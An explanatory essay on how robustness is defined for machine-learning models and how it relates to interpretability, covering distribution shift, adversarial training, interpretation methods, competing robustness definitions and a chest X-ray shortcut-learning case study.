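# How robustness is defined for machine learning models, and what it has to do with interpreting them

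## Basic terms: learned models, shifted data and explanations

In machine learning, a model is robust when some property of it, most often its accuracy, stays stable as its inputs or data change. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained model has learned and how it arrives at its outputs. Engineers design the procedure by which a model learns but do not choose what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues note at the start of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research. A model can therefore give the right answers for reasons that later stop holding, which is why robustness and interpretability are related.

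### Average loss and the test score

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of several classes, for example a photograph to the name of the animal in it. Mathematically it is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters, usually written θ. To fit it, engineers collect examples, each a pair of an input $x$ and its correct label $y$, and pick a loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Training then changes θ in small steps that lower the average loss over the $n$ examples:

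$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

Engineers want low loss on all the data the model will be used on. Statisticians call the expected loss over the whole distribution the risk, and the average loss on the training data serves as an estimate of it, as the textbook chapter Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* explains. This estimate tends to be too low, because training tuned the parameters to those same examples. So engineers hold some examples back as a test set and report the test error, the share of held-out examples that the model gets wrong.

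A test score estimates a model's performance on new data from the same distribution as the test set (in-distribution data), but it does not guarantee similar performance on data from a different distribution (out-of-distribution data). Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, therefore treat good in-distribution performance as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

Dive into Deep Learning describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. The startup had samples from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it used university students as the healthy controls. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and alcohol consumption. Those differences would not help a doctor tell which of two 70-year-old men had the disease. Age is a shortcut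 here, meaning a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not under the conditions of use. Held-out samples from the same patients and students would contain the same shortcut, so the classifier would score very well on them too.

### Three ways for data to shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the statistics of the training data and those of the data met later. The joint probability of inputs and labels factorises in two ways,

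$$P(x,y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x) = P(x \mid y)\,P(y),$$

and the usual names for kinds of shift depend on which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the inputs change while the relation between input and label stays the same. For example, a model learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. A cartoon cat is still labelled "cat", but it looks different from the cats in the training photographs.

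In label shift, the classes become more or less common, but the examples within each class look the same as before. Suppose a diagnostic model flags 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy ones. In a clinic where half the patients are sick, 90% of its flags are correct. In a population where 1% of people are sick, only about 8% of its flags are correct, even though the model and the symptoms are the same.

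Concept shift is a change in the correct answer for the same input. Americans in different regions use different words for soft drinks, so a translation system that uses one region's word will be wrong in another.

Covariate shift and concept shift call for different remedies. For covariate shift, engineers can weight each training example by how much more likely it is in the new data than in the old. This works only if the new kinds of input had some chance of appearing in training, so it would not help a model trained on a collection of photographs to handle cartoons. Concept shift usually requires new labels. Without some assumption about the shift, no method can adapt a model using unlabelled data alone. If the correct label for every cat changed to "dog" and the pictures stayed the same, the unlabelled data would look the same too, and no algorithm could detect the change from it.

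### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Distribution shift concerns a whole population of inputs. An adversarial example is a single input that someone has altered slightly and deliberately so that the model errs although the right answer is unchanged. The standard way to make "slightly" precise is a ball of radius ε around the original input $x$:

$$\{\,x' : \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

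The symbol $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ stands for the largest change to any single pixel value, so the ball contains every image in which no pixel value has moved by more than ε. (Geometrically it is a cube. Other measures of distance give other shapes.)

An ordinary digital image stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. With ε = 8, a value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. Many papers rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1, so the same ε becomes 8/255, or about 0.03. A much smaller ε can be enough to change a model's output. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) did this to an image classifier called GoogLeNet with ε = 0.007, which after that network's own rescaling corresponded to a change of 1 on the 0 to 255 scale.

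One explanation for why tiny changes to an input can greatly change a model's output is that their effects add up. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of its $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$. If an attacker raises every input with a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and lowers every input with a negative weight by $\varepsilon$, the sum rises by $\varepsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, so with an average weight size of 0.01 and a change of 1/255 per input, the sum rises by nearly 6. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out, which is why a model can cope well with noise but still be vulnerable to an attacker.

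For a neural network the attacker needs to know which way to push each pixel, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the input supplies that. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step along its sign. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a stronger, repeated version, projected gradient descent:

1. Start at a random point in the ball around $x$.
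2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, and move each pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Clip any pixel that has left the ball back to its edge (the projection), then return to step 2 for a set number of rounds.

With ε = 8 and α = 2, a pixel that starts at 120 can reach 128 in four steps. A fifth step would take it to 130, and clipping would return it to 128. The method is called "descent" even though it increases the loss, because it descends on the negative of the loss.

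This attack searches for adversarial examples, so failing to find one does not prove that none exists. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but granted that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

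Adversarial training builds the attack into the fitting procedure. Instead of the ordinary average loss, it minimises the average of the worst loss within each ball:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

The inner maximization is the problem an attacker faces, and projected gradient descent solves it approximately. The outer minimization is training. Engineers perturb each batch of examples to increase the current model's loss, update the parameters on the perturbed batch, and repeat.

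The early results were a large improvement but far from a solution. In 2017 the best such network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest attacks that Mądry and colleagues tried. Even a perfect solution would cover only changes within the ball. A photograph taken at night differs from its daytime version by far more than 8 in most pixels, so the objective does not constrain how the model classifies it.

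### Four kinds of interpretation

Some image classifiers recognise certain fish partly by the fingers of the angler holding them, an example that Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) give in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Accuracy stays high if the test photographs also show anglers. A researcher has to look at how the model gets its answer to discover its reliance on fingers before it is given a photograph of a fish in open water.

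An attribution map gives each part of an input a score that is meant to show how much it influenced the output. The simplest version computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel and displays the result as a heat map. In the fish example, the fingers might light up. Projected gradient descent uses a closely related gradient for a different purpose. The map indicates which parts of the image influence the output, but not how the network uses them.

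The other methods examine the model's internal computation. A neural network computes in layers, and the numbers that a layer passes on, called its activations, form a vector $h$. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from $h$, such as whether the photograph contains a hand. High accuracy means that the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it, or the probe may rely on something that merely correlates with hands. One check is to train the same probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well, we learn little about the network from its accuracy on the real labels.

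A sparse autoencoder does not need the researcher to name the property in advance. It is a second network, trained to rewrite $h$ as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In the basic version, training minimises

$$\|h - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1,$$

where $D$ holds the dictionary, $z$ records how strongly each entry is active, and the second term, scaled by λ, pushes most of $z$ to zero. A layer with 1,000 activations might get a dictionary of 8,000 entries, of which a few dozen are active at once. The dictionary is larger than the layer because many researchers suspect that networks represent more properties than they have dimensions, a hypothesis called superposition. Researchers then label an entry by looking at the inputs that activate it most. The labels deserve some suspicion: Barez and colleagues warn that many of the extracted entries may be illusory or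 play no causal part in the model's behaviour.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that reproduces a given behaviour. The best-known example is the circuit that small language models use to continue repeated sequences, such as predicting C after A B C A B. It relies mainly on two attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text. The first head records at each position what came just before it. The second uses these records to find what followed B last time. The explanation here is a mechanism whose parts a researcher can switch off one at a time.

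### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is persuasive but wrong about the model's reasoning, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

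Asking users whether explanations help does not show whether the explanations describe the model accurately either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heat map highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and would make better decisions, even though every map misdescribed the model.

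Tests of faithfulness therefore intervene on the model. For a circuit $C$, a common test replaces every component outside it with that component's average activation and measures how much of the behaviour survives. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the ratio

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is a measure of the behaviour averaged over a dataset, $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything averaged out. If the full model prefers the right answer by 4 points, the emptied model by 0 and the circuit by 3, the faithfulness is 0.75. A ratio of 1 means that the circuit recovers the whole behaviour.

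This is still a proxy. Averaged activations can put the network in a state that no real input would produce, so the test of an explanation can itself suffer from distribution shift. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) acknowledges this objection but uses the method anyway. Different proxies can also disagree. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that strict faithfulness is a "unicorn" and that researchers should measure degrees of it, which seems right because an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out.

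### Two meanings of "feature"

The word "feature" has several meanings in this literature, which causes confusion. To a statistician, features are the inputs or patterns in them. To someone studying the inside of a network, a feature may be a neuron, a direction in the activations, a dictionary entry or part of a circuit. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) traces this ambiguity to disagreement about the right level of analysis.

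An *input feature* is a pattern in the input that correlates with the label, like the fingers around the fish. An *internal feature* is a property that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations, so that moving $h$ along this direction makes the network treat the property as more or less present. A network may ignore an input feature, such as the fingers, and may represent a property that doesn't help predict the label, such as the colour of the water.

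### Three questions

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues found a hint that robustness makes a model easier to interpret. After adversarial training, the weights of their handwritten-digit classifier were visibly more localised and easier to read.

The question of robustness also applies to interpretations. Jacovi and Goldberg found that one working assumption in the field is that if a model treats two similar inputs alike, its reasoning was similar for both. On that assumption, a method that explains the two cases differently is unfaithful.

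Ben Braiek and Khomh suggest that when explanations for new inputs differ from those for familiar ones, the data may have shifted and the model may be making errors. Can interpreting a model show whether it is robust, ideally before it fails?

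## Four ways to define robustness

Whether interpreting a model can show that it is robust depends on how robustness is defined. Researchers use at least four definitions, and the same model can be robust under one but not under another.

### A target, a modifier, a domain and a tolerance

People call a coffee machine robust without saying what it is robust against. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that this is too vague for machine learning and that a claim of robustness needs four parts:

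- the robustness target, which is the property that should stay stable, such as accuracy
- the robustness modifier, which is the thing that changes, such as the data the model meets in use
- the modifier domain, which is the set of changes under which the target has to stay stable
- the tolerance, which is how much the target may change before the model stops counting as robust

With $T$ for the target, $M$ for the modifier, $D_M$ for the domain and $\alpha$ for the tolerance, the model is robust if and only if

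$$d\big(T,\; T \mid do(M=m)\big) \le \alpha \quad \text{for all } m \in D_M.$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between two values of the target. The expression $do(M=m)$, from causal inference (the study of how to work out cause and effect from data), means setting the modifier to $m$. This change can be hypothetical, as long as the target would stay within the tolerance if someone made it.

Suppose a hypothetical classifier that detects a disease from scans is 96% accurate on held-out data from its training conditions. The target is accuracy, the modifier is the hospital that supplies the scans, and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. The classifier scores 94% at hospital A, 93% at hospital B and 78% at hospital C, drops of 2, 3 and 18 points. The same classifier is therefore robust if the domain contains only A and B, but not if it also contains C.

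Someone has to choose the domain, and Freiesleben and Grote think that no choice is right for every purpose. A domain of all possible changes is useless, because every model does badly on some distribution. But a vendor who is free to choose the domain could make a weak model look robust by leaving hospital C out of it, so a buyer should ask how the domain was chosen. The tolerance also depends on the model's use. Freiesleben and Grote would allow a much smaller drop in performance for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

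The domain can include changes that the model itself causes. In one example, a model that predicts loan applicants' default risk is fair at first, but within months better-off applicants have learned to game it and marginalised groups are paying higher interest rates. The target can be a single prediction or an explanation instead of accuracy, and the modifier can be any earlier step in building the model, such as the choice of training data.

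*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) applies this definition to the European Union's AI Act and reduces it to two questions for an assessor: what should be robust, and to what? It answers the first question with the system's performance, measured by a metric that suits the system's purpose.

Taken literally, the formula counts a large improvement as a failure of robustness, because it measures how much performance changes but not in which direction. A model whose accuracy rose from 80% to 90% at a new hospital would exceed a 5-point tolerance. Ben Braiek and Khomh avoid this in their version for engineers, which requires only that performance not degrade by more than the tolerance.

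### Worst-case risk

Freiesleben and Grote's condition gives a yes or no. Engineers who are training a model need a quantity to minimise, and one candidate is the worst-case risk, the highest expected loss over a set of possible changes. Adversarial training does this for small perturbations of each input. Distributionally robust optimisation does it for whole distributions:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\left[L(\theta, x, y)\right]$$

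The set $\mathcal{U}$ might contain every distribution within some distance of the training distribution, or just one distribution for each known group of cases. The second version is called worst-group robustness, and *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) counts it as part of the same literature.

Minimising the worst-case error can favour a different model from minimising the average error. Suppose a second classifier scores 90% at hospitals A and B and 88% at C, and that A and B each treat 45% of the patients and C treats 10%. The original classifier is more accurate across all patients (91.95% against 89.8%), but the second is more accurate at its worst hospital (88% against 78%).

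The same weights also reverse the verdict on the original classifier. Its average drop is

$$0.45 \times 2 + 0.45 \times 3 + 0.10 \times 18 = 4.05 \text{ points},$$

which is within the tolerance, so a classifier that failed on the list of three hospitals passes on their weighted average. This pass is fragile. With equal weights the average drop would be 7.67 points. If A and B split the remaining patients equally, the classifier passes only while C has less than about 16% of the total. Distributionally robust optimisation allows positions in between, where engineers trust the weights only roughly. If each weight could be wrong by up to 0.10, the worst combination would be 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20. The average drop would then be 5.65 points, and the classifier would fail.

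The average drop stays within 5 points under every possible set of weights exactly when the drop at each hospital stays within 5 points, because one possible set puts all the weight on the worst hospital. Someone who demands worst-case robustness is in effect declining to assume any particular weights.

Freiesleben and Grote use this contrast to separate robustness from uncertainty quantification, which estimates how far a result is likely to vary. Uncertainty estimates weight scenarios by their probability, so an unlikely disaster may hardly affect them. Robustness counts every scenario in the domain equally, and failure in a single one can break it. Freiesleben and Grote add that nobody has sensible probabilities for many of the changes that matter most, such as future deployment conditions. That seems right, but it applies only where the probabilities are unknown, and a hospital network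 knows how many patients each hospital treats. The weighted average is the right number for forecasting the network's total errors, but a patient at hospital C faces a 22% error rate whatever the weights are.

### Invariance across environments

Worst-case training requires specifying the possible changes in advance. Another approach compares several sources of training data, called environments, which could be the three hospitals. It looks for patterns that hold in all of them, in the hope that these will also hold in new environments.

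The idea comes from causal inference. If you predict an outcome $Y$ from its direct causes, the relation should stay the same when other parts of the system change, as long as nobody interferes with how $Y$ itself comes about. A prediction based on the make of the scanner has no such protection. A method called invariant causal prediction works backwards from this. For each set $S$ of measured variables, it tests whether

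$$P^{e}(Y \mid X_S) = P^{e'}(Y \mid X_S) \quad \text{for all environments } e, e',$$

and it keeps the variables that appear in every set that passes.

This works for variables such as age or blood pressure, but the single pixels of an image are not plausible causes of anything. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, therefore learns the variables as well. It splits the network into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into internal values, and a final classifier $w$, which turns those values into a label. With $R^e$ for the risk in environment $e$, it solves

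$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } e.$$

The constraint requires one and the same final classifier to be the best possible for this representation in every environment.

A standard test uses handwritten digits coloured so that colour predicts the label. Suppose shape gives the right label 75% of the time in two environments, while colour gives it 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other. A model that could use only one of them would have higher average accuracy with colour. But if the loss rewards accurate probabilities, the best probability to attach to a colour is 0.9 in one environment and 0.8 in the other, so no single classifier based on colour is optimal in both. The constraint therefore excludes colour and keeps shape. In a third environment, where colour gives the right label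 only 10% of the time, the shape model would still be 75% accurate.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) describes the diagnosis behind this method, which is that models fail on new data because they rely on correlations that are easy to fit instead of the causal factors. Critics mostly accept the diagnosis but doubt that the method solves the problem. The exact constraint nests one optimisation inside another, so in practice engineers replace it with a penalty, and a small penalty does not guarantee that the constraint holds. Even the exact constraint covers only the training environments. If colour had predicted the label correctly 85% of the time in both, it would have counted as invariant. The problem is worse when there are several shortcuts. In a linear model, each environment adds only one equation that a combination of shortcuts has to satisfy to count as invariant. Ruling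 out $k$ independent shortcuts can therefore take more than $k$ environments, and medical images may contain hundreds of shortcuts but come from five hospitals.

Experiments with coloured digits support the worry about which environments are available. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) compared several algorithms on environments where colour mostly agreed with the label and one where the relation was reversed. The algorithms stayed accurate in the first kind but did badly in the reversed one. Adding another environment of the first kind did not fix this, but adding a second reversed one brought the worst accuracy much closer to the median, so the kind of environment mattered more than the number.

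Results on medical data are also modest. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that methods designed to generalise across environments clearly beat ordinary training only when the shortcut was extreme. In those cases, models trained the ordinary way relied completely on the shortcut and did worse than chance once its correlation with the label was reversed. The specialised methods did better, but still much worse than ordinary training on data without the shortcut. For now, invariance seems more useful for describing what a robust model should learn than for training one.

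### Agreement between independent models

Philosophers and scientists had a method called robustness analysis long before these training methods existed. They take a scientific result, such as a prediction about how an animal population will grow, and check whether different models all produce it. The population biologist Richard Levins defended the practice in 1966. Every model makes false simplifying assumptions, but if models with different false assumptions agree, the result probably does not depend on any one of them. In Levins's words, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". William Wimsatt later extended the idea to agreement between instruments, experimental procedures and mathematical derivations.

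In 2006 the philosopher Michael Weisberg set out a procedure, which Freiesleben and Grote summarise:

1. Collect a sufficiently diverse group of models that all predict the same result.
2. Look for a structure that they share.
3. Interpret this structure as a cause in the real world.
4. State a theorem: other things being equal, if the common structure is present, the result will occur.

They use climate science as an example. Many different climate models include warming by greenhouse gases, which supports the view that greenhouse gases are a cause of the actual warming.

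The main dispute is about independence. Suppose each of three models wrongly predicts an effect with probability 0.2. If their errors are independent, the probability that all three are wrong is 0.008. If every error comes from one assumption that all three share, the probability is still 0.2 and the extra models add nothing. Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen (2023) report that some critics believe real models are nearly always closer to the second case. They add that a result that fails when the assumptions change can be at least as informative as one that holds. The philosopher Jonah Schupbach suggested in 2018 that independence is the wrong test, and that a new model helps when it rules out a rival explanation for why the earlier models agreed. In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) examines the limits of that account when the evidence comes from models.

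Machine learning researchers usually test one model on many datasets, which is the reverse of robustness analysis. Freiesleben and Grote observe that when researchers do have many models, they tend to merge them into an ensemble to get better predictions rather than study what the models have in common. But they could use robustness analysis too. In *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, Hornischer (2026) suggests training several models on the same data with different random seeds and settings, and checking whether they agree.

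Disagreement between such models would be a useful warning, but agreement would be weaker evidence because the models share their training data. The startup with the blood test could train a hundred networks on its patients and students, and they might all agree because they had all learned to detect age.

### Robustness, generalisation and extrapolation

Freiesleben and Grote claim that robustness does not reduce to any more familiar concept. Their simplest argument concerns extrapolation, which means predicting for inputs outside the range of the training data. Extrapolation assumes that the relation between input and label, $P(y \mid x)$, stays fixed, but robustness also covers shifts that change this relation. For example, if a disease becomes rarer, a patient with the same symptoms is less likely to have it. Extrapolation is therefore at most one kind of robustness.

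In-distribution generalisation also differs from robustness. Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that statistical learning theory sometimes guarantees that accuracy on new data will be close to accuracy on the training data. The guarantee depends on the number of training examples and the flexibility of the class of models, and it no longer holds if the new data come from another distribution. Robustness has no comparable theory, so researchers proceed by trial and error.

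Out-of-distribution generalisation is harder to distinguish from robustness. Freiesleben and Grote object that the term leaves open which distributions the model should generalise to and how large a drop is acceptable. But once those are specified, the result looks a lot like robustness with accuracy as the target. They also say that robustness is a causal concept, but concede that a causal description is excessive for a purely functional relationship. Their best argument is that robustness applies to targets other than performance. For example, the explanations of a model's predictions can change while its accuracy stays the same, and it would be unnatural to call that a failure of generalisation.

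Robustness, on this definition, also differs from generalisation in that it concerns how much performance changes rather than how good it is. For example, a classifier might score 55% in training and 54%, 55% and 53% at the three hospitals. Its largest drop is 2 points, so it satisfies the formula, but it is unclear whether a model that performs poorly everywhere should count as robust.

Freiesleben and Grote reply that such a model has bigger problems than robustness. They treat good in-distribution generalisation as necessary for robustness and say that analysing a model's robustness is only meaningful once the model generalises well enough. This is sensible advice, but the formula doesn't include that condition.

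Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021), in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, accept the awkward conclusion. For them robustness is separate from accuracy, and a classifier that gives every input the same label is as robust as possible. They then prove a result that connects the two properties. Suppose a classifier has accuracy $a$, a perturbation changes the correct label in at most a share $\epsilon$ of cases, and it changes the classifier's answer in a share $\delta$. Accuracy on the perturbed data is then at least

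$$a - \epsilon - \delta.$$

If a model is 96% accurate, and changing the inputs changes 1% of the correct labels and 3% of the model's answers, its accuracy on the changed inputs is at least 92%. Measuring accuracy and robustness separately seems cleaner, since a user can demand that both be high and see what each contributes. Worst-case risk avoids the problem of a uniformly poor model counting as robust, because it measures the level of the loss and not the change in it.

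### Effective robustness

How far a model's accuracy drops depends on both the model and the difficulty of the new data. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted data, but it started much higher and lost 14 percentage points, compared with 5 for the first.

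This happens with recent systems too. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, reports that FastWAM succeeded at 97.8% of tasks under normal conditions and π0.5 at 93.3%. When conditions shifted during the task, FastWAM fell to 70.1% and π0.5 only to 73.8%.

To separate robustness from ordinary accuracy, Taori and colleagues first worked out what accuracy to expect on the shifted data. They took 78 standard models trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, plotted accuracy on the usual test set against accuracy on a shifted one, and fitted a line on a transformed scale. If $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy that this trend predicts for a model with ordinary accuracy $x$, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

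$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big).$$

Suppose the trend predicts 66% for a model that starts at 80%, and 78% for one that starts at 90%. The first model in the example above then has an effective robustness of +9 points, and the second has −2. The same correction would help with hospital C. If classifiers with 96% ordinary accuracy typically score 80% there, a score of 78% is only 2 points below expectation, and most of the 18-point drop comes from scans being harder to classify at C. This helps engineers locate the problem, but it does not make 78% acceptable.

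Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 models under 213 test conditions. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected reproduction of the ImageNet test set, a model's accuracy was almost perfectly predicted by its accuracy on the original. Most techniques intended to improve robustness gave no benefit on natural shifts like this one. Training on much more data sometimes helped, but the notable gains on these shifts were only 1 to 2 points, and one model trained on 300 million images did slightly worse than its accuracy on the original test set predicted.

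Effective robustness can also rise while a model's accuracy on shifted data falls. On a test of whether classifiers stay correct across neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But they were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted data than the models they derived from, because adversarial training had lowered their accuracy in general. Taori and colleagues call this difference in accuracy on the shifted data relative robustness, and say that a useful technique should improve both kinds of robustness.

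The correction depends on having a good trend to compare with. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) points out that for some shifts there is no linear trend, and sometimes the more accurate models do worse on the shifted data. The correction also depends on the choice of ordinary test set. CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, seemed unusually robust when researchers used ImageNet as the ordinary test set, but CLIP had not trained on ImageNet. When they used several ordinary test sets, the advantage disappeared.

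Other results suggest that a model can appear robust because it has already trained on the "new" kind of data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained CLIP models on different selections of images. The selection strongly affected their effective robustness on sketches and other artistic renditions, but barely affected it on natural photographs. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) tested 55 models that had trained on other data before ImageNet. Some had substantial effective robustness on sketches, but none had more than 1.80 points on ImageNetV2.

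### Why a classifier cannot be robust at every input

Adversarial robustness requires a prediction to stay the same throughout a ball around an input. Hornischer proved that no classifier can meet this requirement everywhere if it labels some realistic images as a 2 and others not, and if any realistic image can be turned into any other by small steps through realistic images. Some realistic image labeled as a 2 will then be within distance ε of a realistic image that is not.

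The proof connects an image that the classifier labels as a 2 to one that it does not, through a chain of images each less than ε from the next. If the classifier is robust at every image, it must also label the second image as a 2, then the third, and so on to the last. This is a contradiction, because the classifier does not label the last image as a 2. A classifier with a decision boundary therefore cannot be robust at inputs near that boundary.

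Hornischer's main theorem drops the assumption about small steps. It starts from four principles that seem reasonable:

- If a model shows a behaviour robustly, it shows that behaviour.
- Every trustworthy behaviour is robust.
- If a trustworthy behaviour is absent on some inputs, there is at least one input on which it is robustly absent.
- If a behaviour is trustworthy, it is also trustworthy that a small change cannot trick the model into it.

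Together, the principles imply that trustworthy behaviour has no decision boundaries, so we have to drop at least one principle or change the notion of robustness.

The radius can also depend on the input, so that images near the boundary need only a tiny safe region. *Robust Classification in ML* (Pichler and Tagliaferri, 2026) develops a logic for this kind of definition, in which a classification is robust if it holds throughout some open neighbourhood of the input. Hornischer thinks this definition is too weak if distance means ordinary distance between pixel values. Neural networks typically compute continuous functions, so if a network gives an image more than a 90% probability of showing a stop sign, it also does so for all images that are close enough. Every such network would count as robust, however badly it was trained. Measuring distance in a way that is closer to human judgements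 of similarity might avoid this.

Another option is to require only that most nearby images get the same label, for instance more than 70% of them, with closer images counting for more. Hornischer considers this promising but unfinished. Like replacing the list of hospitals with a weighted average, this approach risks hiding a rare failure.

The theorem is less of a problem for Freiesleben and Grote's definition when accuracy is the target. Their condition compares every hospital with a single starting point, the training conditions, so stability doesn't have to carry over through a chain of small steps. Despite the theorem, engineers can also still report the share of test images on which a classifier is robust, as long as they don't expect that share to reach 100% for every task.

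### What each definition requires people to know about the model

When accuracy is the target, an assessor can test Freiesleben and Grote's condition without access to the model's inner workings, by running the scans from each hospital through the model and counting the errors. Measuring effective robustness also requires only outputs, plus the scores of other models for comparison. Correct labels from the new hospital are often harder to get. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* (Carvalho et al., 2025) proposes a measure that does not need these labels.

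Worst-case risk is easy to measure when the set of changes is a short list of hospitals. When the set is a ball around an image, nobody can test every point, and the usual attacks search it using gradients, which require access to the model's parameters. An attacker who can only send queries may still succeed with adversarial examples built on a different model, because such examples often fool other models too.

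Invariant causal prediction needs data from several environments but no trained network. Invariant risk minimisation requires control over training and constrains the network's internal representation, but engineers can apply it without knowing what the representation encodes.

Weisberg's version of robustness analysis is the only one of these methods that requires looking inside the models, because its second step is to find the structure they share. Freiesleben and Grote say it is hard to apply to machine learning partly because neural networks are opaque. But knowing a model's internal structure could provide information that the other definitions leave out. Grote and colleagues note that outside the textbook cases of shortcut learning, it can be hard to tell whether relying on a particular statistical pattern makes a model more or less robust. An accuracy of 78% at hospital C shows that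 something has gone wrong there, but predicting the accuracy at hospital D requires knowing which patterns the classifier uses and whether D's scans contain them.

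## Chest X-ray classifiers that relied on the hospital rather than the disease

A blood-test classifier that detects age instead of disease is an example of shortcut learning. For several chest X-ray classifiers, the shortcut was the hospital the image came from.

### Recognising the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai, and also tested them on images from a third, in Indiana. They measured performance with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

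A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on held-out images from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. When the two hospitals were tested separately, it scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images and 0.733 on NIH's. The pooled score was higher than either because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. Given one image with pneumonia and one without, a network that can distinguish the hospitals can therefore usually rank the two correctly without using the lungs.

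We can work out how well that strategy does by itself. At those rates, about 92% of the pneumonia images in the pooled test set came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from NIH. Suppose a rule gives every Mount Sinai image a high score and every NIH image a low one. It ranks a random pair correctly if the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, which has probability 0.92 × 0.80 = 0.736. If both images come from the same hospital, which has probability 0.248, the scores tie and the pair counts as half. The AUC is then

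$$0.736 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.248 = 0.86.$$

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule.

Another of their networks, trained to identify the hospital, did so correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of the regions, on average, were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

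This shows that the information was available, but a pneumonia network might still have ignored it. So Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how strongly the hospital predicted the disease. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital, and 5% of all patients had pneumonia. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is too large to be chance. I think this is the strongest evidence in the paper, because the researchers changed the correlation themselves.

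Training and testing at a single hospital might not avoid the problem. Another network distinguished X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken on its inpatient wards without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only after checking the images by hand.

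### COVID-19 data from separate sources

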